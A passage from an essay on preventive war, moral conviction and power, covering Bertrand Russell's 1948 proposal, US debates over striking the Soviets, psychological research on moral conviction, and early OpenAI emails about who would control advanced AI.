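Russell's argument did require the war to be short and winnable. Perkins agrees with Lackey that Russell had his facts wrong about this in 1945. If the war would have been long, with Soviet armies occupying most of Europe, it might have been worth 0.1 instead of 0.4. At q = 0.5, the threat would then have been worth making only if the Soviets were more than 44% likely to give in. Once the Soviets had atomic bombs, a war might be the catastrophe Russell wanted to prevent.

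In November 1948, at Westminster School in London, Bertrand Russell described three alternatives if Soviet aggression continued. The West could fight before the Soviets had atomic bombs, fight after they had them, or submit. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. Newspapers reported that he had called for immediate war. Perkins argues that Russell was comparing possible wars to answer a question about Britain's chances of surviving one, and that he actually recommended strengthening the Western alliance.

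In the same talk, however, Russell said that the alliance must impose itself on the whole world and remain uniquely powerful "until the world has been educated into a unified sanity". Perkins takes this to mean a show of strength followed by decades of schooling and exchange visits, which is roughly what happened in the Cold War. Even on this gentle reading, the West would decide when the rest of the world had been educated enough, as the French were to decide when Africans had become civilised.

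Russell left out peaceful coexistence, which he came to support in the 1950s. The great war he feared has not happened, but this is only weak evidence against his forecast, because a war can fail to happen even when it was likely.

### What Russell remembered

Russell's later statements about this period conflict. In 1951 he admitted in the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped threats would make the Soviets accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he told the American magazine *The Nation* that the story of his support for a preventive atomic war was "a Communist invention". Marseille published the 1948 letter in 1954. Russell said he had given permission without considering the letter's contents. When a BBC interviewer asked in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, Russell replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He said he had denied it earlier because he had completely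 forgotten.

Russell's biographer Ronald Clark accused him of falsely denying the record. Perkins argues that the early denials were accurate if "preventive war" meant an attack without an ultimatum, and that Russell referred readers to his 1951 admission in the 1953 letter. But if Russell could cite that admission in 1953, it is hard to believe his later excuse that he had completely forgotten the policy it described.

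Perkins suspects that Russell had forgotten the letter to Marseille, was embarrassed when it reappeared, and admitted to something less serious than what he had written. In his autobiography, Russell wrote that his main defence of his 1948 view was that he had thought Russia "very likely to yield". In the letter, he had said the opposite. By then he was a leader of the movement against nuclear weapons, and Perkins thinks the full story would have damaged his standing there, though nobody can prove that this was his motive. Russell had a long record of stating unpopular opinions openly, but he still described this one as milder than it had been.

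### Generals and holy causes

Some Americans went further than Russell. James Burnham, a political writer and former Trotskyist, argued that if a sudden, massive blow would save lives and improve the chances of a workable world order, striking it was "morally obligatory". Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, quotes him asking why, if war was coming anyway, a longer and bloodier one would be morally better. A longer and bloodier war would not be better, but the argument depends on knowing that war is coming, which Burnham could not know.

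American officers had a different difficulty because their country prided itself on never striking the first blow. Some of them proposed to change what counted as a first blow. Major General Orvil Anderson was the main author of a 1947 report on the air war against Japan. It argued that an enemy who builds a force intended to destroy America has already committed an act of war, so destroying that force first is "defensive action and not aggression".

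The board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini made a similar proposal that year. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the proposal to the White House with the relevant paragraphs bracketed for the president's attention. In a covering letter, Defense Secretary James Forrestal referred to legislation that would make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Retaliation ordinarily follows an attack. Officials who saw nothing wrong with striking first would not have needed to redefine the word, so they evidently felt somewhat bound by the rule against it. But the legal change they suggested would have allowed a president to break that rule while appearing to keep it.

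The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. On 25 August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, spoke at the Boston naval shipyard to a crowd that Time magazine put at 100,000. Matthews was an Omaha lawyer, a prominent Catholic layman and a fervent anti-communist who knew little about strategy. He said the United States should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". According to *What Are We Waiting For?*, an account of the controversy, he said the patriots of 1775 had been "aggressors for freedom" in "a most holy cause", and that Americans should now become "aggressors for peace".

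Trotsky's comparison with the slave who breaks his chains has the same weakness. The patriots fought for their own independence, whereas Matthews wanted to force other nations to cooperate.

A few days later Anderson, who now ran the Air War College in Alabama, told a newspaper reporter that he could destroy Russia's five atomic bomb sites in a week if ordered to. He said that when he met Christ, "I think I could explain to Him that I had saved civilization" (History News Network, *Quote of the Day*, 2006).

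Anderson seems to have had a conscience. He assumed that he would be judged for the attack, and he was confident that he would pass. That judgement mattered more to him than any court-martial, but it would come only after the bombs had fallen, and the people living near the five sites would have had no chance to object.

The Charlotte News (1950) reported on 2 September that the Air Force had suspended Anderson. General Hoyt Vandenberg, its chief of staff, said that the service was "first, last and always an instrument for peace". Anderson next commanded a wing in Texas that trained aircraft mechanics and other ground crew. According to Silverstone, Vandenberg and Forrestal had themselves recommended during the Berlin blockade of 1948 that President Truman consider carrying out a war plan that called for about a hundred atomic bombs. Anderson's mistake, at least in part, was to say such things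 to a reporter. Matthews was publicly rebuked but stayed in office until he became ambassador to Ireland in 1951.

### Truman's refusal

Truman answered both men on the evening of 1 September 1950, in a broadcast about Korea. He said that Americans did not believe in aggressive or preventive war, which he called "the weapon of dictators" (Truman Library, 1950). In his memoirs he added a practical objection: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

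The broadcast was a moral statement, but it was also useful. American troops were fighting in Korea under the United Nations flag, alongside allies who feared a wider war. In the same speech, Truman said he hoped the people of China would stay out of the fighting and that the United States did not want Formosa, now usually called Taiwan. A president with no private objection to preventive war might well have said the same things that week.

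The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret paper written five months earlier, is better evidence because it was not meant to reassure the public. It described the Soviet Union as bent on world domination and called for a rapid military build-up. It also considered deliberately starting a war, and presented the case for doing so fairly. Advocates argued that the Soviets were already in effect at war with the free world, and that democracies might never mobilise without the shock of a real war. NSC 68 called the second argument powerful "in the light of history".

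Its first objection was practical. Atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and Soviet forces could still overrun most or all of Europe and Asia. A long war would then destroy the free institutions of Western Europe that the United States was trying to protect.

NSC 68 also made a moral case against a surprise attack. Such an attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people would doubt that the war was just or that the United States had honestly tried everything else, and even more would doubt it abroad, so it would be hard to build a satisfactory international order afterwards. NSC 68 called these considerations "no less weighty because they are imponderable" and concluded that they ruled out an attack unless it was demonstrably a response to a blow already on its way or about to fall.

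Most of this passage is about what other people would think was wrong. Even someone who did not share the public's scruples could see that a government would find it hard to lead a country ashamed of what it had done. This may be one of the main ways moral convictions restrain power in a democracy, since a leader who lacks them still has to deal with voters, soldiers and allies who have them.

NSC 68 also bears on Russell's milder proposal. In discussing negotiation, it noted that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviets into acceptable agreements. Yet its exception for an imminent attack left some room for striking first. It told the armed forces to be ready to hit the Soviets, if possible, before they could deliver their own attack.

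### Scruples or too few bombs?

Silverstone's *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) argues that a shared belief that preventive war was wrong had "a decisive restraining effect" on American policy in the early Cold War. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, likewise says that moral aversion to starting a war was probably the most important explanation for this restraint. Silverstone's 2003 paper was more careful about the years of the American monopoly, saying that America's moral limits "were never truly put to the test" before 1949 because the country had so few bombs.

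In April 1947 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that not one bomb was ready for immediate use. The arsenal held 13 bombs that July and about 50 a year later. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) explains that the planners did not know this, because the commission kept its figures secret even from them, and that they assumed they would have at least a hundred. They also had too few bombers, and the bombers' range was so limited that some crews would have had to fly one-way missions to reach their targets. Crews would also have had trouble finding the targets, because much of the intelligence was out of date. The Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies had some 250 divisions, at least on paper, against fewer than 20 Western ones.

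In the Harmon Report of May 1949, a military committee estimated that an atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry without breaking the people's will to fight. The bombing might even unite Soviet citizens and make them fight harder. Robespierre had made much the same prediction about armed missionaries. But the committee did not advise against using the bomb. As Gentile notes, it concluded that nothing else could do serious damage to the Soviet war effort so quickly.

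If these estimates were right, the United States did not have a decisive lead, and Bostrom's historical example is weaker than it looks. A country that could not be sure of winning had good reason to hold back, whatever its morals. Someone with a lead in AI might not face the same obstacles.

The shortage of bombs doesn't fully explain why the United States refused preventive war, because the shortage was partly the result of Truman's own choices. Silverstone points out that Truman spent considerable effort on a plan for international control, which would have covered America's own bombs, and never ordered a crash programme to prepare for a preventive war. A president who badly wanted to attack would have started by building the means to do it. But Truman was also trying to cut military spending, and Battle adds that he feared visible rearmament would provoke the Soviets. He also expected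 the United States to stay ahead for years. Each of these reasons could have kept the arsenal small even if he had no moral objection to using it.

In the previous section, we looked for choices in which conviction and interest conflict. From 1945 to 1949 both were mostly reasons not to attack, so we can't tell from the decision which was responsible. It could easily have been both. By 1950 the American arsenal had grown to about 300 bombs, while NSC 68 estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 20. Silverstone regards that year as the best evidence for the moral explanation, since Truman had more bombs and still refused in moral terms. But interest was still a reason to refuse, because the Soviets could now hit back at least a little and their army could still march into Western Europe.

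Opinion polls have a similar limitation, since they show that most Americans opposed a preventive war but not why. In July 1950, 79% opposed declaring war on the Soviet Union and 15% were in favour. In August 1954, 76% rejected going to war while the United States was still ahead in atomic and hydrogen bombs. Most Americans expected a major war with the Soviets eventually, so they accepted much of Russell's forecast. Silverstone regrets that nobody asked them for their reasons. Some may have thought a preventive war would be murder, and others may have feared dying in it.

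President Eisenhower did not share Truman's distaste for the idea. In 1953, worried that an endless arms race would lead to war or dictatorship, he suggested that "our duty to future generations" might require the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. He raised the question with his advisers more than once. By the end of 1954 he had rejected the idea because the Soviets could retaliate and kill millions of Americans, he could not imagine what to do with the world after such a victory, and Congress could not debate a surprise attack in secret. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, gave a moral reason, writing that no man should "arrogate to himself the power to decide" that mankind would benefit from killing tens of millions of people.

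Eisenhower's case shows that a president could hold back from preventive war without a firm rule against it, at least when the enemy could retaliate. Truman treated preventive war as something his country did not do, while Eisenhower thought it should be reconsidered whenever circumstances changed. The rule might still matter, because fear of retaliation would not have stopped Eisenhower if the Soviets had lost the means to retaliate.

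The rule forbade starting a war but hardly addressed killing civilians once one had begun. The United States had burned Japanese cities in 1945, and its 1947 war plan called for dropping 34 atomic bombs on 24 Soviet cities, including seven on Moscow. According to Battle, many Air Force leaders had moral concerns about bombing cities. Their commander, Carl Spaatz, replied that the target was the source of the enemy's strength, which in practice meant the cities.

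By 2003 the rule had much less influence. Congress authorised a war against Iraq with the support of 77% of the Senate and 69% of the House of Representatives, although Silverstone found that even supporters of the war had no evidence of an imminent Iraqi attack. This fits the view that Americans had not attacked the Soviet Union mainly because it was strong, since Iraq was far weaker and had no nuclear weapons. But half a century had passed, and the terrorist attacks of September 2001 had made many Americans more willing to strike first. Silverstone found that opponents of the war in Congress most often objected to attacking without an imminent threat, so some of them still held the conviction that Truman had expressed in 1950.

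## What does moral conviction do to people's respect for rules and procedures?

The psychologist Linda Skitka has spent more than two decades asking people whether their opinions have a moral basis, which pollsters of the early Cold War did not ask. Her studies deal with abortion, assisted suicide and criminal trials, not atomic war, but they test whether people who feel morally sure of the right result still care how it comes about. That matters for any leader who might take control.

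### Measuring conviction

Skitka and her colleagues ask people whether an issue is moral to them, rather than deciding in advance. People rate on a five-point scale how much their feelings about the issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions" and how much they rest on fundamental questions of right and wrong. In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, a review of this research, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) criticise researchers who guess instead of asking. One study of the 2004 American election treated abortion as a moral issue and the Iraq war as a non-moral one, although some voters surely thought the war was morally wrong.

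A strong opinion isn't always a moral one. An accountant may be certain that her firm should lease its vans, and care a great deal about it, without thinking that people who buy vans are bad. Researchers therefore ask separately how extreme, important and certain an opinion is, and they usually find that moral conviction predicts things that these measures do not.

Moral conviction is distinct from religious conviction, and the two can have opposite effects. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trust Your Gut?* describes a national survey in which people with stronger moral convictions about assisted suicide trusted the Supreme Court less to decide the issue, while more religious people trusted it more.

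Three studies covering 21 issues, including gun control and immigration, found that people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to see their own view as an objective fact (a correlation of 0.50) and as true for every time and culture (0.44). These correlations mean that conviction accounted for about a quarter of the differences between people on the first question and a fifth on the second. The link is substantial, and people who see their moral view as a fact have little reason to put it to a vote, but others can hold a firm moral view and still doubt that it is a fact.

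Like much of this research, the 21-issue finding is a correlation. Conviction may make an opinion feel like a fact, or people who see the world in black and white may have more convictions. Researchers can't randomly assign people to believe that abortion is murder, so they usually vary the case people judge.

### A trial and a shooting

Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, gave 123 American students a newspaper report about the murder of a young married couple and the arrest of a man called Smith. In one version, Smith had bragged to friends about the killings, so readers knew he was guilty. In another, one of his friends had bragged instead, and in a third, people who knew the case disagreed. Half the students then read that the state gave Smith a proper trial, sentenced him to death and executed him. The others read that a victim's father shot him dead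 outside the courthouse before the trial.

Students who thought Smith was guilty rated his death about equally fair whether he was executed after a trial or shot, and students who thought he was innocent rated it equally unfair. The trial made a significant difference only for students who were unsure of his guilt. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated the fairness of the execution at 0.35 and of the shooting at −1.29.

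In an earlier experiment with 136 students, the procedural violation was a detective's lie to get a search warrant. Whether the verdict matched the defendant's actual guilt or innocence accounted for 41% of the variation in how fair students thought the outcome was, while the procedure accounted for 3%.

These students were not quite endorsing vigilantes. One of the statements they rated was "Smith deserved what happened to him", and a person can believe that a murderer deserved to die without believing that the father had a right to kill him. When asked about the procedure itself, the students rated the trial as fairer than the shooting, but only by about half a point. They rated both the trial and the shooting two points fairer when Smith was guilty than when he was innocent. Only about twenty students read each version, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in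 how they judged the two deaths.

The students knew who had committed the murders because the experimenters told them. The father in the story had no such source, and neither does Henrik, whose certainty about the plague comes from his own forecast. Courts hold trials partly because people who feel certain are often wrong.

Skitka and Houston also surveyed 61 students about trials in general. The students agreed strongly, with averages above 7 out of 9, that justice requires convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent. But they averaged only 5.08, near the middle of the scale, on whether they could tolerate some guilty people going free for the sake of a just legal system. Since they had strong convictions about verdicts and only moderate support for the rules of proof, it is not surprising that the verdicts mattered more to them. Most of the research is limited in the same way, because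 it measures convictions about outcomes. Someone like Marta, who is just as convinced that nobody may punish without a trial, might have answered quite differently.

### Decisions that people reject

Before the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that states could decide whether to allow assisted suicide, researchers asked Americans how legitimate and fair they thought the Court was. Moral conviction predicted who would accept the ruling better than these opinions did. People with strong moral convictions against assisted suicide considered the decision unfair and not binding, however highly they had thought of the Court. Hanson and colleagues found similar results after the Court struck down bans on same-sex marriage.

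People with strong convictions are not generally hostile to institutions. Skitka (2002) found that whether people held a moral conviction about abortion, civil rights or immigration was unrelated to how fair they thought political institutions were, as long as those institutions posed no obvious threat to the conviction. So even if a leader had sincerely respected the courts for twenty years, we could infer little about what he would do the first time a judge forbade something he saw as a duty.

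Psychologists disagree about how completely moral conviction displaces concern for procedure. Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler argued in 2008 that people with strong moral convictions still care about fair procedures. In *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns*, Skitka and Mullen (2008) replied that the answer depends on when researchers ask, because people who dislike a decision tend to conclude afterwards that the procedure was unfair. Opinions collected after the decision may therefore be a result of the reaction they are supposed to explain. Opinions of the procedure collected beforehand had "surprisingly little or no effect" on whether people accepted the decision. Skitka and Mullen conceded that these earlier opinions sometimes predicted how fair people thought the procedure was afterwards, so a reputation for fairness can still help with people who are sure of the right answer.

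Giving people a say in a decision does not necessarily make them think better of the result. In a 2009 experiment by Christopher Bauman and Skitka, some participants had a voice in choosing a charity that took a side on abortion. Everyone thought having a voice was fairer than not having one. But people with strong convictions about abortion judged the choice of charity only by whether it was on their side.

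Mullen and Nadler (2008), in *Moral spillovers*, looked for effects on behaviour. They had 117 students read about a doctor on trial for an unlawful late-term abortion. On a scale from −3 to 3, students with strong pro-choice convictions rated their willingness to accept the verdict at an average of 2.07 for an acquittal and −0.58 for a guilty verdict, while the verdict made little difference to the others. The researchers had also lent everyone a pen, secretly numbered in ultraviolet ink. Pro-choice students were more likely to keep the pen if the jury had convicted the doctor. In a second experiment, students who remembered somebody else's moral violation were more likely to cheat on a task than students who remembered something that had merely made them angry.

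The trial experiment is weaker evidence about procedures. Half the students read that the jury was stacked and that the judge had stopped the doctor from making a closing statement. They recognised that this was unfair, but it had no significant effect on how fair they thought the verdict was. This was also true of students without convictions about abortion, so conviction cannot have displaced a concern for procedure. The researchers also had too few pro-life students to analyse, so they tested only one side of the debate.

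*Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (Alam and Rai, 2025) reports five larger experiments, three of them preregistered. In the first, 528 people read that the police had fined a man $1,000 and given him 100 hours of community service for peacefully protesting against either government corruption or laws that ban cruelty to animals. Those who read about the corruption protest rated the legitimacy of the police at 3.15 out of 7, compared with 4.50 among those who read about the animal cruelty protest. They were also less willing to obey the police (4.78 compared with 5.49).

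A further experiment with 608 people also varied whether the police had a reputation for fairness or corruption. A good reputation made the police seem more legitimate but did not make people more willing to obey. Alam and Rai got the same result with 272 people who had criminal records, and again when John was handing out leaflets about litter.

This is some of the best evidence that a moral disagreement can spread from one decision to an authority's other orders. But the participants may have been reasoning sensibly, since punishing a man for opposing corruption is evidence of what a police force is like. Most participants also said they would still obey to some extent. Alam and Rai acknowledge that their descriptions of John's cause had a stronger effect than their descriptions of the police's reputation, so the two are hard to compare.

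None of these people had any power over the authority they were judging. Keeping a pen after rejecting a verdict is minor compared with what a president who considers a ruling not binding might do with an army. Power might make leaders act more readily on their convictions, or the responsibility might make them more careful, and we cannot tell which from these experiments.

### Bargaining and duty

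Marta's alternative to taking control is a treaty, which requires compromise. In research that Skitka and colleagues review, Andrew Delton and colleagues (2020) adapted bargaining games from economics to represent compromises on political issues. People who held their position with moral conviction made more aggressive demands and compromised less when they thought the other player disagreed with them. Another study found that people who moralise an issue are less supportive of politicians who are willing to negotiate over it, so voters may resist a treaty even when their leader is willing to compromise.

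If several presidents have strong convictions about how to prevent a plague, those convictions alone could cause their talks to fail. Henrik could then cite the failure as proof that only control would work, even though his own refusal to compromise helped cause it.

Maryam Kouchaki and colleagues found in 2018 that the stronger people's moral convictions on an issue are, the less choice they feel they have in decisions about it. Henrik takes this step when he moves from "may" to "must", and Weber's politician who "can do no other" is similar. Feeling this way is not evidence that no other option exists. The feeling might also restrain people, because Marta could feel just as strongly that she must not take control.

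G. Scott Morgan studied a graduate assistants' strike, a campaign for a faculty union and a compulsory university exam. In all three cases, people with stronger convictions intended to do more, apparently because they felt obliged to. Believing that their actions would make a difference did not explain the link in any of the cases. Joining a hopeless strike out of duty may be admirable, but Henrik's argument depends on his plan working, and a sense of duty could lead him to act without knowing whether it will.

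Pressure may strengthen the link between moral conviction and intolerance. The link is stronger when people's minds are busy with another task and weaker when they are in a mindful state. A leader in a crisis is much more likely to be preoccupied than mindful.

### Refusing orders and resisting majorities

Most people would want a soldier to show the same independence from authority if his commander ordered him to fire on a crowd. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, many volunteers obeyed instructions to give another person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Milgram concluded that few people have the resources to resist authority even when its orders conflict with basic morality. Skitka and colleagues object that he never asked the volunteers whether they saw the situation in moral terms. Some may have acted against a moral conviction, but others may have had none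 about what they were doing.

There is more direct evidence about resistance to majorities. Novak and Skitka describe an experiment in which students gave their opinions on extreme interrogation, then came to a laboratory at least a day later and encountered a majority in favour of torture. Those with stronger moral convictions against torture were less likely to give way, even after the researchers allowed for other aspects of the strength of their opinions. Other experiments found that people also kept to their moral positions in public.

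Conviction can also make people generous. During a refugee crisis in Hungary, people with stronger convictions about it were more likely to work in shelters, collect donations and give money.

A takeover that needs many helpers can therefore fail if those helpers refuse on moral grounds. Henrik's inspectors might refuse to threaten a foreign government even if he was certain that they should. But an officer who refuses to join a coup and an officer who leads one to save the nation could give the same answers to Skitka's survey questions.

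### Conviction and violence

*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) reviews evidence that moral conviction can encourage dogmatism, intolerance and violence. The evidence includes seven experiments with 3,570 people in France, in which those more morally committed to gender equality were more likely to find research on hiring discrimination convincing. They were also more likely to conclude that employers had discriminated against women when the evidence showed the opposite. If this is typical, a leader's conviction could distort the forecast he uses to justify his actions.

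Other studies measure how well people know when they are wrong. Participants judge which of two patterns contains more dots and then say how confident they are. People whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy tend to be more dogmatic about politics, and their moral convictions are especially unlikely to change when they learn what the rest of the population thinks. Decety and colleagues say the direction of cause is unclear. Conviction may weaken self-criticism, poor self-criticism may produce rigid convictions, or something else may cause both.

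Some findings in this field have not held up well. One study reported that many opponents of genetically modified food were moral absolutists who would reject it whatever its benefits. Later research suggested that most of these supposed absolutists had not understood the question or could not give a valid answer.

A brain-scanning study by Decety and colleagues adds a little evidence. When students looked at photographs of violent protests for causes they supported, those with stronger moral convictions showed more activity in regions that respond to reward. The students also rated how appropriate the violence was, but judging a photograph is very different from taking part in violence. The researchers do not claim that conviction is harmful in itself or that violence is always unjustified.

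How someone holds a conviction may matter more than how strong it is. *The role of moral identity in ideological obsession and violent extremism* (Bélanger, Snook and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of passion for a cause. People with an obsessive passion feel compelled to pursue it, stake their self-worth on it and push other goals aside. People with a harmonious passion may care just as much but can step back and make room for the rest of their lives. An earlier meta-analysis, which pooled many studies, found a correlation of 0.50 between obsessive passion and violent political intentions.

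Bélanger and colleagues asked people how much they identified with pictures of heroes, villains and victims. Among 202 Democrats and 232 Republicans, those with a more obsessive passion identified more with the villains, and people who identified more with villains tended to support political violence more. Those with a more harmonious passion tended to identify with the heroes. In an experiment with 315 environmentalists, putting people in an obsessive frame of mind made them identify more with villains and support violence more. In another experiment, 179 supporters of Black Lives Matter supported violence more after taking on a villain's role.

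According to the paper, these people probably did not consider themselves evil. It suggests that obsessive believers come to see a villain as someone who does necessary harm for a good cause. That would fit Trotsky's defence of taking hostages. It fits General Anderson less well, who expected to tell Christ that he had saved civilisation, so people who see themselves as heroes can evidently talk themselves into violence too.

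*An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, a 2026 study covering 40 countries, also found that obsessive passion was one of the three most consistent predictors of willingness to use violence for a cause, along with feeling discriminated against and accepting justifications for violence. The last predictor overlaps with the outcome, since someone who intends to use violence probably already thinks it is justified.

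Studies of what extremists have actually done are less clear. In an abstract reprinted by National Affairs, researchers reported that more ideologically committed extremists had higher odds of civil disobedience (odds ratio 1.36). Commitment made almost no difference to their odds of joining a violent plot (0.95) or committing violence (1.02), although it did predict violence among jihadists. Commitment might still influence who becomes an extremist.

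Paul Hill believed that abortion was murder, and in 1994 he shot dead a doctor who performed abortions and the doctor's bodyguard. Sloman's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* quotes his last words before his execution, when he told those who agreed with him to "do what you have to do to stop it". Millions of Americans share Hill's belief about abortion, but very few have attacked anyone. Some are probably less certain than he was, but others are just as certain that killing a doctor is also murder.

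## Have AI leaders argued that they should be the ones in control?

Unlike nearly everyone who took part in these experiments, the heads of AI companies might someday be able to overpower a rival. Several of them describe their work as a moral duty, and some of their private messages to each other are public because two of them ended up in court.

Three claims are easy to confuse: that someone should build advanced AI first, that they should control it once it exists, and that they should use it to rule other people. Suppose a valley will get a dam no matter what anyone does. A careful engineer might argue that she should build it because her rivals cut corners. That argument doesn't entitle her to sole control of the sluice gates. If she had sole control, the farmers downstream would depend on her goodwill, even if she never wanted to threaten them.

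### Better us than Google

OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, grew out of an email that Sam Altman sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Musk was the head of Tesla and SpaceX. The email is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through Musk's lawsuit and by OpenAI. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the project would support all regulation.

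At this point Altman was arguing only for building AI first. A month later he described who would control it. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and "the 5 of us would decide" what that meant when it was not obvious. The five were Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

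Altman also wrote that he wanted to use AI for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people had it seemed the safest. He probably saw the five-person board as a safeguard, and charities are ordinarily run by small boards. But if the technology had turned out as powerful as he expected, five technology businessmen would have decided what was good for everyone, and it would have been fair to ask them Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?"

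By December, morality seemed to be an advantage in hiring. Altman had heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's first researchers. He told Musk that the researchers felt great and were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk told the new staff that "we have right on our side and that counts for a lot".

In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His email gave no evidence for this accusation that DeepMind wanted to use AI to rule others. That April he wrote that OpenAI was created so that no single company or person would control AI's power.

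However, OpenAI's founders did not plan to share everything. In January 2016, someone warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, partly agreed. He told his colleagues that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Everyone should enjoy the benefits, he said, but it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

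Sutskever's reasoning is sensible as a safety measure, but it changes what OpenAI was offering the world. People would receive the technology's benefits from OpenAI and depend on its goodwill, rather than having the technology to use as they like.

### Does a careful builder make AI safer?

Altman's argument can fail even if nobody can stop AI and OpenAI is more careful than Google. A new competitor may not win, and it may make everyone hurry. Let p be the chance that the newcomer finishes first, a the amount by which AI would be safer in its hands, and d the safety that everybody loses because of the extra competition. Joining the race makes the world safer only if

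p × a > d

Suppose Google has a 60% chance of building AI safely and OpenAI would have an 80% chance. If OpenAI has a one-in-four chance of finishing first, its joining the race raises the chance of a safe outcome by five percentage points (0.25 × 20). But if the extra competition lowers both companies' chances of building AI safely by six points, the world would have been safer without OpenAI. A newcomer that was certain to win could lower those chances by almost 20 points and still make the world safer. Anyone who enters the race because they expect to be safer than their rivals therefore has a strong motive to get well ahead.

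Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work on AI at Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that he did not think OpenAI could seriously compete with Google. If OpenAI kept publishing its research, he added, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and use it on a much larger scale.

Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can use Altman's argument, including people who distrust Altman. Musk decided that only Tesla had a chance of becoming a counterweight to Google, and in 2023 he founded another AI company, xAI. Each new company adds to the competition, even if its founders sincerely believe it is the responsible one.

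OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* argued for building AI that far surpasses people because it would lead to a much better world, and because stopping it would be difficult and risky and might require something like worldwide surveillance. The difficulty of stopping it is a serious reason to doubt that a ban would work, but it does not show that having one more company build such AI makes things safer.

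### The dispute over Musk's control

By July 2017 Sutskever believed that OpenAI needed far more computing power. He told Musk that it should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and that with enough money it had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI [artificial general intelligence] is born". Sutskever was arguing for building AI first, not for ruling anyone, though setting its initial conditions would also have given OpenAI a good deal of control over it. Greg Brockman, another founder, expected the work to become a government project at some point.

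The founders agreed that they would need a company that could take investors' money, and began to negotiate over who would run it. On 28 August Shivon Zilis, a go-between, summarised for Musk what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They would let him have nearly full control for two or three years, but they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk called this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

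Two weeks later Musk described a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would change quickly. He could appoint four directors, and the other three founders would hold three seats. The board would grow to twelve, or probably sixteen if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". He wanted every director to understand technology and have "strong & sensible morals". On a board of sixteen Musk would have a quarter of the votes, and he wrote that the founders "should probably lose" if everyone else was against them.

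This plan would have let Musk keep control for as long as he liked, though it looks like a plan to give it up. He wanted each new director to have the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of his four appointees could have rejected every candidate and preserved his majority of four votes out of seven. The existing directors would also have judged whether a newcomer's morals were sensible.

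Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting Musk's terms, but on 20 September they sent him an email headed "Honest Thoughts", saying that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he did not want this, but they had seen during the negotiation how much control mattered to him. He had insisted on being chief executive, for example, while saying that he hated the job. They feared that he would keep control once AGI was near, "despite current intent to the contrary". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and so thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

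Sutskever and Brockman objected to what Musk would be able to do, so they did not have to show that he was lying about his intentions. Their reasoning resembles that of the theorists who think that having power over people is enough to dominate them. They objected to control by one person, however, and still hoped that OpenAI would build AGI.

They also admitted that they had not pressed Musk about control because they were thinking about the money they might make in two or three years. They had avoided thinking seriously about what would happen if they succeeded, because it "seemed so hubristic". Their modesty had nearly led them to hand over AGI without asking who would control it, though modesty is usually a good trait in powerful people.

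They were just as blunt with Altman, saying they could not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive and asking, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?" Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* cited these lines as evidence that Altman's colleagues had doubts about him years before the public did. In his published reply, Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

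Musk answered within ten minutes that he had had enough. He left the board in February 2018, according to the account OpenAI (2024) released with its own selection of the emails. Shortly before Musk left, Brockman wrote to him that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". Brockman thought OpenAI should try to stay a non-profit and work harder on safety to keep that high ground. He also wanted it to adopt the Cold War slogan "better red than dead", meaning that OpenAI would not risk destroying the world to win a close race. Brockman was willing, at least in principle, to let a rival build AGI first, whereas Russell had dismissed submission as unthinkable in 1948.

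### What the court case revealed

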